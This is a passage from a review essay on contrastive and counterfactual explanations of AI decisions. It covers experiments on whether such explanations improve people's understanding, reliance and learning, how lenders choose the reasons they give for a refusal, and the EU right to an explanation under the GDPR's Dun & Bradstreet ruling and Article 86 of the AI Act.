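When two ships approached head-on, three of the four officers rejected the proposed manoeuvre. They wanted to contact the other ships and take a route that broke a navigation rule. The explanations couldn't help them compare the two routes, because they mentioned only the advantages of the program's proposal. Three officers also said they would rather choose the alternative themselves. The study had no control group, and Jose and colleagues warn that people may like a new tool just because it is new. The study is therefore better evidence of what such users want than of whether the explanations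 make ships safer.

### Understanding the system

Tests of understanding have been less encouraging. In an automated driving experiment reported by Winikoff, Omeiza and colleagues compared contrastive explanations with ordinary answers to "why" questions. The contrastive explanations did not significantly change how well people understood the car, but people who received them were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. This may be because we judge whether someone is to blame by comparing what they did with what they should have done. Comparing the car's action with one alternative can help with that judgment without showing how the car will behave in general.

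Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, measured several outcomes in one experiment. They asked 236 people online to estimate the prices of Dutch houses from ten facts about each, such as the size of the garden and the year of construction. There were four groups:

- no explanation of the AI's estimates;
- feature importance, which showed how much each fact contributed to an estimate;
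- single counterfactuals, which gave one set of changes that would lower the estimate by €50,000;
- interval counterfactuals, which gave a range of values for each fact instead of a single value.

Participants estimated the prices of 20 houses while looking at the AI's estimate and the explanation. For the next 20, they had to estimate the true price and predict the AI's estimate before seeing it. Predicting the AI's estimate is a fairly direct test of understanding, and no group was significantly better at it than the others.

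Röber and colleagues also list earlier experiments on single counterfactuals. The explanations improved people's performance on objective tests in several of these experiments but not in others. People's own reports of how useful or satisfying the explanations were have been more consistently positive, so a company that only asks its users whether its explanations help may get a more favourable answer than a test would give. Röber and colleagues cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing a way to generate counterfactual explanations evaluated it with users.

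#### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also understand an explanation and still draw unjustified conclusions from it. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation showed the smallest set of feature changes that would give an applicant the score he wanted. All nine could use it to work out what he should change, but seven also concluded that those features had mattered most to his original score.

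The loan formula from earlier shows why this is a mistake. On one measure of distance, the smallest change that would have got the applicant her loan was a fourth year in her job. A year in the job adds one point, while her late payment took away three. If the bank told her only about the fourth year, she might well think her short time in the job was the main problem.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because we can't interpret them correctly without knowing details they leave out. Giving participants more information did not reliably solve the problem. When they saw several kinds of explanation together, they often relied on their favourite and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably correct them either. One participant still thought the features in the counterfactual were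 the important ones after reading an explanation that directly measured each feature's importance.

Xuan and colleagues then built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that tells users why the explanation they are viewing can't answer their question and then offers one that can. They tested it on 316 people with two other kinds of explanation: importance scores, and curves that show how the AI's score would change as one feature varies. After the chatbot session, participants answered ten questions without it. For six of these, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the average share of correct answers.

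| What participants received | Importance scores | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Chatbot that points out what the explanation can't show | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Chatbot that also offers a suitable explanation | 76.0% | 72.0% |

With importance scores, the full chatbot raised accuracy on the four answerable questions from 68% to 80%, so people did learn to read the explanation better. Caution alone could also have raised overall scores, because someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%, which is better than the people who saw only the explanation. The experiment did not include counterfactuals, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot would correct the mistake that seven of the nine interviewees made.

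### Deciding with the AI's help

In the first part of the house price experiment, people who saw interval counterfactuals made more accurate estimates than people who saw no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations after a transformation of the errors (p < 0.05). The improvements for single counterfactuals (0.12, p = 0.08) and feature importance (0.10, p = 0.16) were not significant. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so all three may have helped slightly and about equally, although Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior.

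In the last part of the experiment, participants chose whether to make each estimate themselves or leave it to the AI. The interval group left it to the AI significantly more often than the group with no explanation. In the statistical model, the odds were about 54 times higher, which seems implausibly large. When three of the ten facts about a house were hidden, this difference disappeared, and every group chose the AI more than half the time. People tended to make larger errors than the AI, so relying on it more was probably sensible. It would have been a mistake with a worse AI, but Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy.

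An explanation may persuade people even when the AI is wrong. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. Some also saw an explanation of how important each feature was, without any foil. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the suggestions, which was no better than the AI's own 73%.

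When the AI disagreed with people's first choice, they switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% if it was wrong. Text explanations made people much more likely to switch, but did little to help those with no experience of AI tell good suggestions from bad ones. With these explanations, this group switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

Many participants seem to have read the explanations carelessly. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation as an attention check, and 87% of those shown that explanation failed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case. Across all the cases, people took about half as long over their second choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people read explanations closely only when the AI's suggestion surprises them.

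The decision times alone don't establish this, because people who already agree with the AI have little to reconsider, with or without an explanation. But the suggestion fits the idea that people ask "why" when something surprises them. If the suggestion is right, an explanation will have the most effect when someone would have chosen differently from the AI, and the obvious foil is then the choice they would have made.

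### Learning to decide alone

The best evidence that contrastive explanations help people comes from an experiment on learning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca and colleagues asked 628 people online to choose exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is a 62-year-old retired woman who isn't very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities.

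In an example from Buçinca and colleagues, an AI recommends Pilates for Natalie. The one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of Pilates, including its low intensity and the fact that people often do it in groups. In the contrastive explanation, the participant first reads that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, and then that resistance training might build more muscle but Pilates would do more for her flexibility. Buçinca and colleagues used a model of how people had chosen in the past to find this foil, the alternative to Pilates.

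They compared five conditions:

- no AI;
- the AI's suggestion with a one-sided explanation;
- a contrastive explanation with the predicted foil;
- a contrastive explanation with a random foil, presented in the same way;
- a contrastive explanation that appeared after participants had chosen, with their own choice as the foil.

People who saw the predicted foil improved significantly more at choosing exercises without help than people who saw one-sided explanations, and they were no less accurate while they had the AI's help. This result is more useful than a rise in trust, because people may lose skills that they leave to an AI. Buçinca and colleagues mention earlier evidence that accountants' skills had declined after years of using an automated system, and that the decline became apparent only when the system was withdrawn.

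Learning and accuracy were similar whether the foil was the choice people actually made or the predicted one, though we might expect people to learn most when it is their actual choice. People who saw the predicted foil felt more competent and more in control, perhaps because people don't like being corrected once they have committed themselves. The comparison is uneven, because people whose own choice matched the AI's got a one-sided explanation instead of a contrast.

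The evidence that the choice of foil matters is weaker. People learned more with a predicted foil than with a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing any two options side by side, or from having less to read. The predicted foil was what an average person would choose, so predicting each user's own choice might work better. Buçinca and colleagues tested only short-term learning and say further research is needed to find out whether it lasts.

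The second part of the house price experiment included a similar test, in which participants had to estimate prices before seeing the AI's estimate. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. But Röber and colleagues told participants the true price of each house after they had estimated it, so participants could learn about house prices without any explanation. That left less for the explanations to add.

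#### What a single contrast can hide

A contrast directs attention to one difference, which may stop people from noticing others. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020), in *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, tested this on 340 adults who could discover patterns that predicted an outcome. The patterns were imperfect, and people had to find more than one kind to make the best predictions. Those who committed to a particular contrast, either between agents or between the things they acted on, were less likely to discover the other patterns.

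This is compatible with the exercise study. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo's participants had to look for patterns while committed to one kind of contrast. Buçinca and colleagues' participants received explanations from an AI, and the important difference could change from flexibility for Natalie to intensity or a preference for the outdoors for somebody else. The risk is greater for a system that always uses the same kind of contrast. If a bank's program explained every refusal by comparing the applicant's income with a higher one, its loan officers might never notice how much late payments matter.

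### How much an explanation could have helped

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people who made decisions with AI. About half of the studies provided explanations, but the explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. The explanations may have been bad, or people may have had little left to gain. Guo and colleagues propose a way to tell the difference.

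They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how all the available information relates to the outcome and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Let R₀ be this decision-maker's average score without any information about the particular case, and R_X the score with all of it. Let R_H be the score if the only information is what people choose when they have no explanation. We can then calculate three values:

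- Theoretical value = R_X − R₀, the most that anyone could gain from using the information about each case.
- Complementary value = R_X − R_H, the part of this gain that people's own choices don't already capture.
- Behavioural value = people's average score with the explanation − their average score without it.

Suppose each of seven exercises is the best one for a seventh of the characters, and the score is the share of correct choices. Someone who knew nothing about the characters would be right 14% of the time. If an ideal decision-maker who read the descriptions were right every time, the theoretical value would be 86 percentage points. Suppose also that people are right 60% of the time by themselves, and that an ideal decision-maker who saw only their choices could do no better than copy them. The complementary value would then be 40 points, and an explanation that raised people's accuracy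 to 65% would achieve 5 of those points, or an eighth.

Guo and colleagues also prove that the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from the explanation. A program computes the explanation from the details of the case and the AI's output, so the explanation can't add any information about the outcome. Explanations can therefore help only because people don't make full use of the information they already have. A good foil might help by drawing attention to the details that matter.

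They applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their judgments captured about a fifth of the theoretical value. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews improved it by 8. But highlighting random words improved it by 7, so even when an explanation helps people do better, its content may not be the reason.

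In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. One kind of explanation gave the evidence for both possible answers, which is close to a contrastive explanation. These explanations made no difference to accuracy for books and reduced accuracy by 2 points for beer. None of the explanations contained much information that people's own judgments didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues think researchers could have predicted this result by first testing people without explanations.

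This helps make sense of the experiments on contrastive explanations. Buçinca and colleagues scored exercises with a fixed rule that covered intensity, goals and preferences, so anyone who learned the rule could improve a lot. In the house price experiment, participants could already see the AI's estimate, and the AI's model accounted for 77% of the variation in prices. An explanation could help them only if it showed when the estimate was likely to be wrong. Winikoff's participants had no decision to make, so his experiment couldn't have shown that explanations improve decisions.

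The framework needs some adjustment to measure learning, because its ideal decision-maker already knows how everything is related and so has nothing to learn. We could treat a later decision made without the AI as the task, and compare people who had seen explanations with people who hadn't.

### Why the results differ

Whether contrastive explanations appear to help depends largely on what researchers compare them with. Winikoff and Buçinca and colleagues both found advantages over explanations that gave every reason, but Winikoff found no clear advantage over giving no explanation. Contrastive explanations are usually shorter, so a short explanation without a foil might work just as well, but neither experiment included one. The comparison with random foils comes closest to testing this, and predicted foils did only slightly better than random ones.

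The relevance of the foil probably matters too. In the house price experiment, every counterfactual described how the AI's estimate could have been €50,000 lower. Participants wanted to know the true price, so they had no particular reason to ask about this difference. Explaining why the AI's estimate differed from their own might have been more useful. It would also have allowed a fairer comparison with the exercise study, where the foil was a mistake people were likely to make.

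The experiments also define success differently. Röber and colleagues measured trust by how often people let the AI decide, while Winikoff asked people how much they trusted the system. The officers in the ship study liked explanations that didn't give them enough to act on. In the exercise study, people felt more competent when the foil was predicted than when it was their own choice, although they had learned about the same amount. Designers might therefore choose different foils for the same decision, depending on whether they want users to be satisfied or to manage without the AI.

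## Who chooses the contrast, and what the law requires

The applicant in the loan example would have got her loan with $5,000 more income, with no late payment or with a fourth year in her job. She would also have got it if the pass mark had been 8 instead of 9, or if the bank took off two points for a late payment instead of three. All five statements are true and explain why the bank refused her rather than approving her. The first three keep the bank's rule fixed and change a fact about her, while the other two keep the facts about her fixed and change the rule. A bank that chooses the answer will probably choose one of the first three. She then learns what to change about herself, but not why the pass mark is 9. Garfinkel saw the same kind of choice in the proposal to explain riots by differences between rioters and their neighbours.

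### How lenders select reasons

Even if we take the rule as given, somebody has to decide which facts about the applicant to mention. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compare two ways of choosing them. One is to find the nearest input that gives a different result. The other comes from American credit law, which requires lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four. A lender can give a reason as vague as "length of residence", because it need not say how or why that counted against the applicant.

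The official guidance suggests two ways to find these reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These are different contrasts, so they can give different reasons. The table applies both methods to the loan example, using invented averages.

| Comparison | Average income | Average late payments | Average years in job | Main reason for the refusal |
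|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | $50,000 | 1 | 2 | Income (2 points lower) |
| All applicants | $40,000 | 0.5 | 4 | Late payment (1.5 points lower) |
| Her own application, changed as little as possible | | | | Time in job (one year short) |

Barocas and colleagues say it isn't clear that lenders use the two official methods. But the example shows that a lender could choose among three accurate reasons for one refusal. Principal reasons are supposed to show the applicant what counted most against her, while the nearest alternative shows her what she could change. If the main factor were something she couldn't change, such as her race, the nearest alternative might involve a different factor and leave her thinking that the result had been under her control.

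#### Four assumptions

Barocas and colleagues argue that such explanations are useful only under assumptions that people rarely examine. One is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose the bank tells our applicant that she needs an income of $45,000, and she finds a new job that pays that. Her time in the job falls to zero, so her score drops to 9 − 3 + 0 = 6. She would need $60,000 in the new job to get the loan. If she had stayed in her old job for another year, she would have got it without a raise.

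Another assumption is that the lender's data can show how large each change is. A year in a job might count as the same size of change as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. Neither figure measures how hard it would be for her to raise her income or stay in a job longer.

The explanation also assumes that she can consider the loan separately from the rest of her life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance shouldn't stay in the old one to improve her credit score.

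Finally, it assumes that the model stays the same, that moving in the recommended direction always helps, and that there are only two possible results. A model might favour people who have been in their jobs for two to four years over those who have stayed for five, so an applicant could overshoot. Most lenders also set an interest rate, so a lender could tell her how to qualify for an expensive loan, and she might never find out that a cheaper one was available.

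The last example shows how much power the choice of foil gives a lender. The lender might choose the interest rate it thinks is right for her, or the one that makes it the most money. It could give better advice if it knew about her health, family and plans, but collecting this information would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox.

#### Possible solutions

One reply is that these problems come from giving only one explanation. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several, and suggested combining a change in income with a change of career so that the alternative is realistic. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter's group also wanted the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If the applicant made the recommended changes, the bank would have to give her the loan, even if it had since changed its model. This would solve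 the problem of changing models, but not the others.

A lender could also let people try out changes to their applications. Barocas and colleagues think this may be the most promising approach, but warn that it could reveal the model. In the loan example, anyone who could see the scores of four suitably chosen applications could work out the whole formula. Lenders want to protect their trade secrets and stop people from gaming the system, so few are likely to offer such a tool freely. This is a good prediction about lenders, but it doesn't show that the tool would leave applicants worse off.

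Barocas and colleagues make three proposals of their own:

- Lenders should disclose how they choose their explanations.
- The law might require them to explain decisions in the applicant's best interests, as it requires lawyers to act in their clients' interests.
- Researchers should study what people actually do after they receive an explanation.

The first would at least tell our applicant which comparison the bank had made, but it wouldn't let her ask for another. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano raised similar concerns around the same time.

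### Different people's questions about one system

The applicant is only one of the people who might want an explanation of the bank's program. The table gives an example for each of four roles.

| Who asks | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the new version refuse more people than the old one? | The pass mark rose from 8 to 9. |
| User (a loan officer) | Why did it refuse her when I would have approved her? | It takes off three points for a late payment, which you thought was minor. |
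| Affected person (the applicant) | Why did you refuse me rather than approve me? | You needed a fourth year in your job. |
| Auditor | Why does it refuse young people more often than older people with the same income and payment record? | It gives points for years in the job, and young people have usually had less time to earn them. |

The applicant and the auditor get answers about the same part of the formula. But the applicant can't tell from her answer that the bank refuses young people more often, because that pattern appears only across many decisions. Someone who received only the auditor's answer wouldn't know how to get a loan.

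People in the same field can also want different things. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025), in *MetaExplainer*, cite research in which clinicians preferred explanations based on medical science, while clinical researchers preferred explanations of the data. Their program, MetaExplainer, therefore starts with the user's question and works in three stages:

1. A language model puts the question into a logical form and decides what type of explanation it needs, such as a contrastive, counterfactual or case-based one.
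2. The program runs a method that suits this type. For a counterfactual explanation, it searches for altered inputs. For a contrastive one, it calculates how much each feature contributed to the prediction.
3. A language model turns the result into ordinary prose.

Chari and colleagues tested it on a program that predicts diabetes from the records of 768 women. The first stage identified the right type of explanation for only 27 of 53 test questions, and for none of the five contrastive ones. It did better with requests for the reasons behind a decision (11 of 12) and with counterfactual questions (3 of 3). Even when the system recognises a contrastive question, the importance scores it calculates don't necessarily use the foil the user had in mind.

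The written explanations from the last stage also did poorly, scoring only 25% on a measure of how well the material being summarised supports the text. In one example, a user asks about a prediction that a 55-year-old man with a body mass index of 18 has diabetes. MetaExplainer replies with two rules. One is that people with an index of 32.25 or less do *not* have diabetes, which is the opposite of the prediction it was supposed to explain.

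Twenty students and researchers who work with AI rated the system. Chari and colleagues report that 67% were positive overall, but they count neutral answers as positive. Even on this count, only 33% were confident that the system worked well, and 33% liked using it to make decisions. By the same count, 87% were interested in contrasts and wanted to know why the AI had not made some other decision.

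The participants rated explanations of the data most useful for their goals (4.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, versus 3.89 for contrastive explanations). This may only reflect their own work with AI, and patients might have answered differently. The study also had no other system for comparison, so it gives little evidence that sorting questions by type helps people, though the failures in the first stage show that the sorting is difficult.

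### Explanations that people owe one another

Whoever gives an explanation might not decide which question it answers, though we have assumed so far that they do. Khalifa suggests why in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, drawing on research into what people say when someone objects to their behaviour. Suppose John leaves the dishes dirty and his roommate Tim complains. John can admit that he was wrong, offer an excuse (he had a busy week), justify himself (they had agreed he would wash up every other week) or deny that Tim has any reason to complain.

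Khalifa thinks all explanations are replies of this kind, but to objections about what someone believes or infers rather than about chores. Copernicus held that the Earth moves. His critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift (parallax), yet they seemed fixed. Copernicus replied that the stars were much further away than people had assumed. He gave up the claim that the stars were really fixed and justified the weaker claim that they only appear fixed.

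On this account, someone can demand an explanation of why P rather than Q only if Q was reasonable to expect; merely imagining Q does not make it a legitimate foil. What is reasonable to expect depends on which ideas are still in dispute in the community, meaning that some members accept them, others reject them, and both have adequate grounds. Copernicus's critics could ask about parallax because the Earth's movement was still in dispute.

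Khalifa doesn't discuss AI, but his account implies that if well-informed people disagree about where the pass mark should be, the applicant can reasonably ask why it is 9 rather than 8. Telling her about the fourth year in her job doesn't answer that question. She has no similar claim to know why the bank didn't give her the money as a present. So neither the bank nor the applicant has complete control over which question the bank should answer.

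Neither of them can decide alone whether the answer is good enough. Khalifa distinguishes three standards. An explanation may satisfy the person who asked, it may be true and rest on reliable reasoning, or it may be acceptable to a well-functioning community. He emphasises the last, because the first would let astrologers settle what counts as a good explanation and the second would rule out Copernicus, who wrongly believed that orbits are circular. Following the philosopher Helen Longino, he says a well-functioning community must have recognised places for criticism, public standards, a willingness to respond to criticism and an appropriate distribution of intellectual authority.

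This is a useful standard for the bank, since an applicant who knows little about credit scoring may accept a poor answer. But Khalifa considers only objections that somebody in the community has already thought of, so if nobody had ever questioned the use of late payments, the bank wouldn't have to defend it. Also, not every request for an explanation seems to be an objection. A child who asks why the sky is blue usually isn't challenging anyone's right to believe it. The account fits refused applicants better, because they often do want to object, but they need somewhere to do so.

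### What the Court of Justice decided

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to challenge certain decisions that companies fully automate, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this information must include.

A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman in Austria, whom the Court calls CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. The phone company made the refusal, but under an earlier ruling that Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes, a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social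 and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

A court in Vienna had to decide what information the agency still had to give her. The court's expert recommended giving her the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

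In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the agency had used and how it had reached the result, because she couldn't otherwise challenge the result effectively. The Court said that a company must explain its system even if the system is complex, but that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because neither is concise and easy to understand.

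The word "actually" matters here. A plausible story that didn't match the agency's calculation would not meet this requirement, however much CK liked it.

The Court also said that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This partly supports the argument of Wachter and colleagues that counterfactual explanations could satisfy the GDPR. But the Court didn't require such explanations or say that one would always be enough. It left the decision to the Vienna court and discussed only profiling of the kind in CK's case.

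Another part of the judgment requires a contrast more directly. If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it reported to her, the agency would have to explain the difference.

The judgment also limits when a company can cite trade secrets to withhold an explanation. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't have a general rule, as Austria did, that trade secrets always take priority. This partly addresses the worry that useful explanations would reveal too much of the model, because a court can examine information that a company wouldn't show to the public.

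### Article 86 of the AI Act

CK's right depends on the decision being automated. If a loan officer looks at the program's score and then decides for himself, the GDPR right may not apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers such cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

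She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. agentliability-eu's guide to the provision, *EU AI Act Article 86*, points out that the organisation that uses the system has to answer her, not the company that built it. The right doesn't cover AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water or electricity. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it matters most when a person makes the decision with the help of AI.

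The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

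But Article 86 would be hard to use before December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirement that developers give organisations the information they need to explain a system's output. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives December 2027 as the date for the obligations of organisations that use high-risk systems, and mentions no exception for Article 86.

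A transitional rule makes an earlier claim even less likely to succeed. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market or in use before the new date falls within the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A bank that started using its program in 2026 could therefore argue that it owes our applicant no explanation under Article 86, even in 2028, as long as it hasn't significantly changed the program's design.

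### Contrasts that the rules leave to the institution

Under the GDPR, the applicant can expect to learn how the bank used her data, and a court may accept an explanation of what would have happened with different data. Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to know what part the AI played. This might help her distinguish the program's judgment from the loan officer's, but the article doesn't explicitly require the bank to tell her what the officer would have decided without the program.

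She can't count on a comparison with another applicant. A company can ask an authority or court to first examine information like the other people's scores that the expert wanted CK to see. Neither rule specifically mentions a comparison with her own application from last year. The auditor's question about young and older people also falls outside an individual's right to an explanation of one decision, though anti-discrimination laws may give her other ways to raise it.

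The law also doesn't clearly require the bank to justify its scoring rule. The bank may have to tell her that it takes off points for late payments, but that doesn't explain why it takes off three points rather than two, or why the pass mark is 9 rather than 8. If Khalifa is right, social norms may entitle her to ask these questions, but the legal right to an explanation doesn't guarantee her an answer.

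The bank also keeps some control over which change it mentions. The Court of Justice referred to "a variation" in the data without saying which variation, or how many, a company should choose. The bank probably couldn't mention only the fourth year in her job, because she must also be able to understand that it used her income and payment record. But once it has told her this, it can still present the fourth year as the way to get a loan, and the judgment doesn't require it to say how it chose that change over the others.
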